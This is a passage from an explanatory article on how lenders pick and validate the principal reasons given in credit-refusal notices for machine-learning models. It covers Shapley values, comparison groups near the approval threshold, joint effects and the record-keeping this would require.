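|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Overdue accounts | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Use of available credit | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

Grouping the features mattered for the second applicant. When Nair and colleagues scored the ten features separately, three measures of overdue debt had shares of 31.3, 28.9 and 16.6 per cent. A notice with two reasons would have given her overdue debt twice and left out the length of her credit history, which had a share of 26.5 per cent. Grouping also avoids testing the model on some impossible applicants, such as one with four overdue accounts but no overdue debt.

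Nair and colleagues add that the model itself must never raise its risk estimate because of something that ought to lower it, such as a longer credit history. Otherwise, the lender could not give reasonable explanations. A network they built to obey six rules of this kind had an AUC of 0.797 on test data, compared with 0.787 for an unrestricted one, so the rules did not reduce accuracy in this simulation.

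The example shows that the procedure is practical. Nair and colleagues judged whether the results made sense given the features' values and their importance in the model, but did not test whether the procedure selects the right reasons.

### What the law supports, and what it leaves open

Other organisations, including the lender Upstart and the software company Zest AI, have proposed tools for the same task, and the research organisation FinRegLab has tested such tools using its own criteria. Shanklin and colleagues chose the Wells Fargo procedure because its designers had described it in more detail. They examined its choice of reference profile and its method for dividing effects that depend on several factors.

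They find that both the law and its purposes support using a reference profile close to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, one of the CFPB's examples uses people who only just passed, and an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how she fell short of the mark.

Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference. They list several options, including the median of each feature and the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. They caution that the nearest point relies on the lender's estimate of where approval begins, and that the lender may find it hard to explain to customers why each was compared with a different profile.

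In their example, however, the reference is far from the pass mark, which is a 25 per cent chance of default, or log-odds of −1.10. The first applicant's log-odds were −0.88, so she missed approval by 0.22. The procedure divided up the difference between her and the reference, which was 3.24, more than 14 times her shortfall. Nearly all of that difference was the gap between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one. Her inquiries alone contributed about five times her shortfall, so fewer inquiries would probably have been enough for approval, but the notice would give her short credit history as the main reason for refusal.

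How to treat joint effects is harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3, and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the joint factors would lower the log-odds by the full 4. If the lender had a wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, she would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

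A notice with four reasons would name every factor in this example, so the omission depends on the limit of two reasons. But a longer notice can also omit factors if the model uses more of them.

Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone misses factors that can replace each other, as CIU missed the guarantor and the collateral. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the regulation doesn't settle how to rank factors with joint effects. A lender that uses Shapley values has to argue that the largest shares of the difference are the principal reasons.

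They also show that, among notices of a fixed length, the procedure always selects the ones that score best on a version of faithfulness correlation. This version replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and checks whether the output falls more when the group contains more of the named factors. A lender that validated its notices with this test would be certain to pass, because the test and the procedure rank notices in the same way.

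### Two groups that only just passed

A lender that compares refused applicants with people close to the pass mark must still decide which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and refused the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. (Agus Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper.) They compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 people who had only just passed. One group was a random sample, and the other consisted of the people whom the model's decision trees treated most like the applicant.

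Changing the group changed the main reason for 32 per cent of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the data changed it for only about 7 per cent, so the choice of group mattered much more than the model's errors. In the case below, the applicant, the model and the pass mark stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

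| Factor | Against a random sample | Against the most similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit, such as credit cards | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.76 | 1.75 |

A positive number counts against the applicant. Only about half of the random sample had ever paid late, so her late payments stand out, while her use of credit is average for that sample. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but she stands out from them because she owes about twice as much on a similar credit limit.

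The random sample fits the CFPB's first example more directly, because that example uses the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark, not of a selected group of them. The similar group may be more useful to her, because it shows how people with comparable payment problems still got credit. But a lender could hardly call the two results substantially similar when the main reason in one is missing from the other. Sudjianto and Burakov regard the choice between them as a matter of policy that can't be settled by calculation.

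The case also shows that a notice can mislead when it doesn't explain how a factor counted. Against the random sample, the second reason would be "length of credit history". Her oldest account is more than 24 years old, which counts against her because Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built a simulation in which a new credit history lowers the risk for people who use much of their credit. She would probably read the reason as "too short", when her history was in fact too long. Nair and colleagues' condition on the model is meant to prevent such reasons.

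When a lender scores related features as a group, a high score for revolving credit also doesn't show whether the notice should name the applicant's balance, her credit limit or the share of the limit that she uses. The share is the balance divided by the limit, so changing any one of the three changes at least one of the others. The lender needs a separate rule for choosing which to name.

### What the lender's file would have to contain

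The CFPB's comments on notices don't require lenders to test the method that selects their reasons. *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (Chen and Storchan, 2021), a paper from JPMorgan, said there was no consensus on how to check whether an explanation is correct. The list below is therefore an inference from the research and the official interpretation, not a legal standard.

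To show that its reasons are faithful, the lender would need to keep:

- the applicant's data exactly as the model received them, the version of the model, her score and the pass mark, with a record of whether the model, an employee or a fixed rule refused her;
- its rules for grouping features, choosing the comparison group and deciding how many reasons to give, with dates to prove that it adopted them before it saw her explanation;
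- the full table of scores, including the factors that the letter leaves out, with a check that they add up to the difference between her and the comparison group;
- the model's output when each factor in turn takes the comparison group's value, so that an auditor can find any unnamed factor that would have reversed the refusal by itself;
- the share of refused applicants whose main reason changes when the lender switches to another defensible comparison group;
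- results from artificial applicants and a model with a known formula, including factors that matter only in combination and factors that can replace each other.

The lender can use the fourth of these records to identify which letters need a second look. For the reason Shanklin and colleagues give, the record doesn't determine which factors are the principal reasons.

To show that its reasons are understandable, the lender would need to test its letters on people like its applicants. They should read a letter, say which factors counted against the applicant and whether each was too high or too low, and predict whether a particular change would get her the loan. A satisfaction survey would not be enough. The regulation accepts "length of credit history" as a reason, but only a test would show how many readers think the history was too short when the model had penalized a long one.

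To show that the letter, chart and table agree, the lender would need to keep all three as the applicant received them, and the result of an automatic comparison made after the last edit. The letter can name fewer factors than the table, but each factor it names must count against the applicant in both the table and the chart, and it must not leave out any factor with a larger adverse score than one it names. All three must use the same groups of features and the same comparison group. The lender should also name the comparison group in each, although the regulation doesn't require it.

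The lender may not want to give the applicant the whole file. Chen and Storchan warn that people who receive detailed explanations can pool them to reconstruct a confidential model. Outsiders worked out Chase's 5/24 rule for credit card applications just by comparing its decisions on different people. An auditor could examine the tests and the comparison data in confidence, while the applicant receives the letter, the chart and her own scores.
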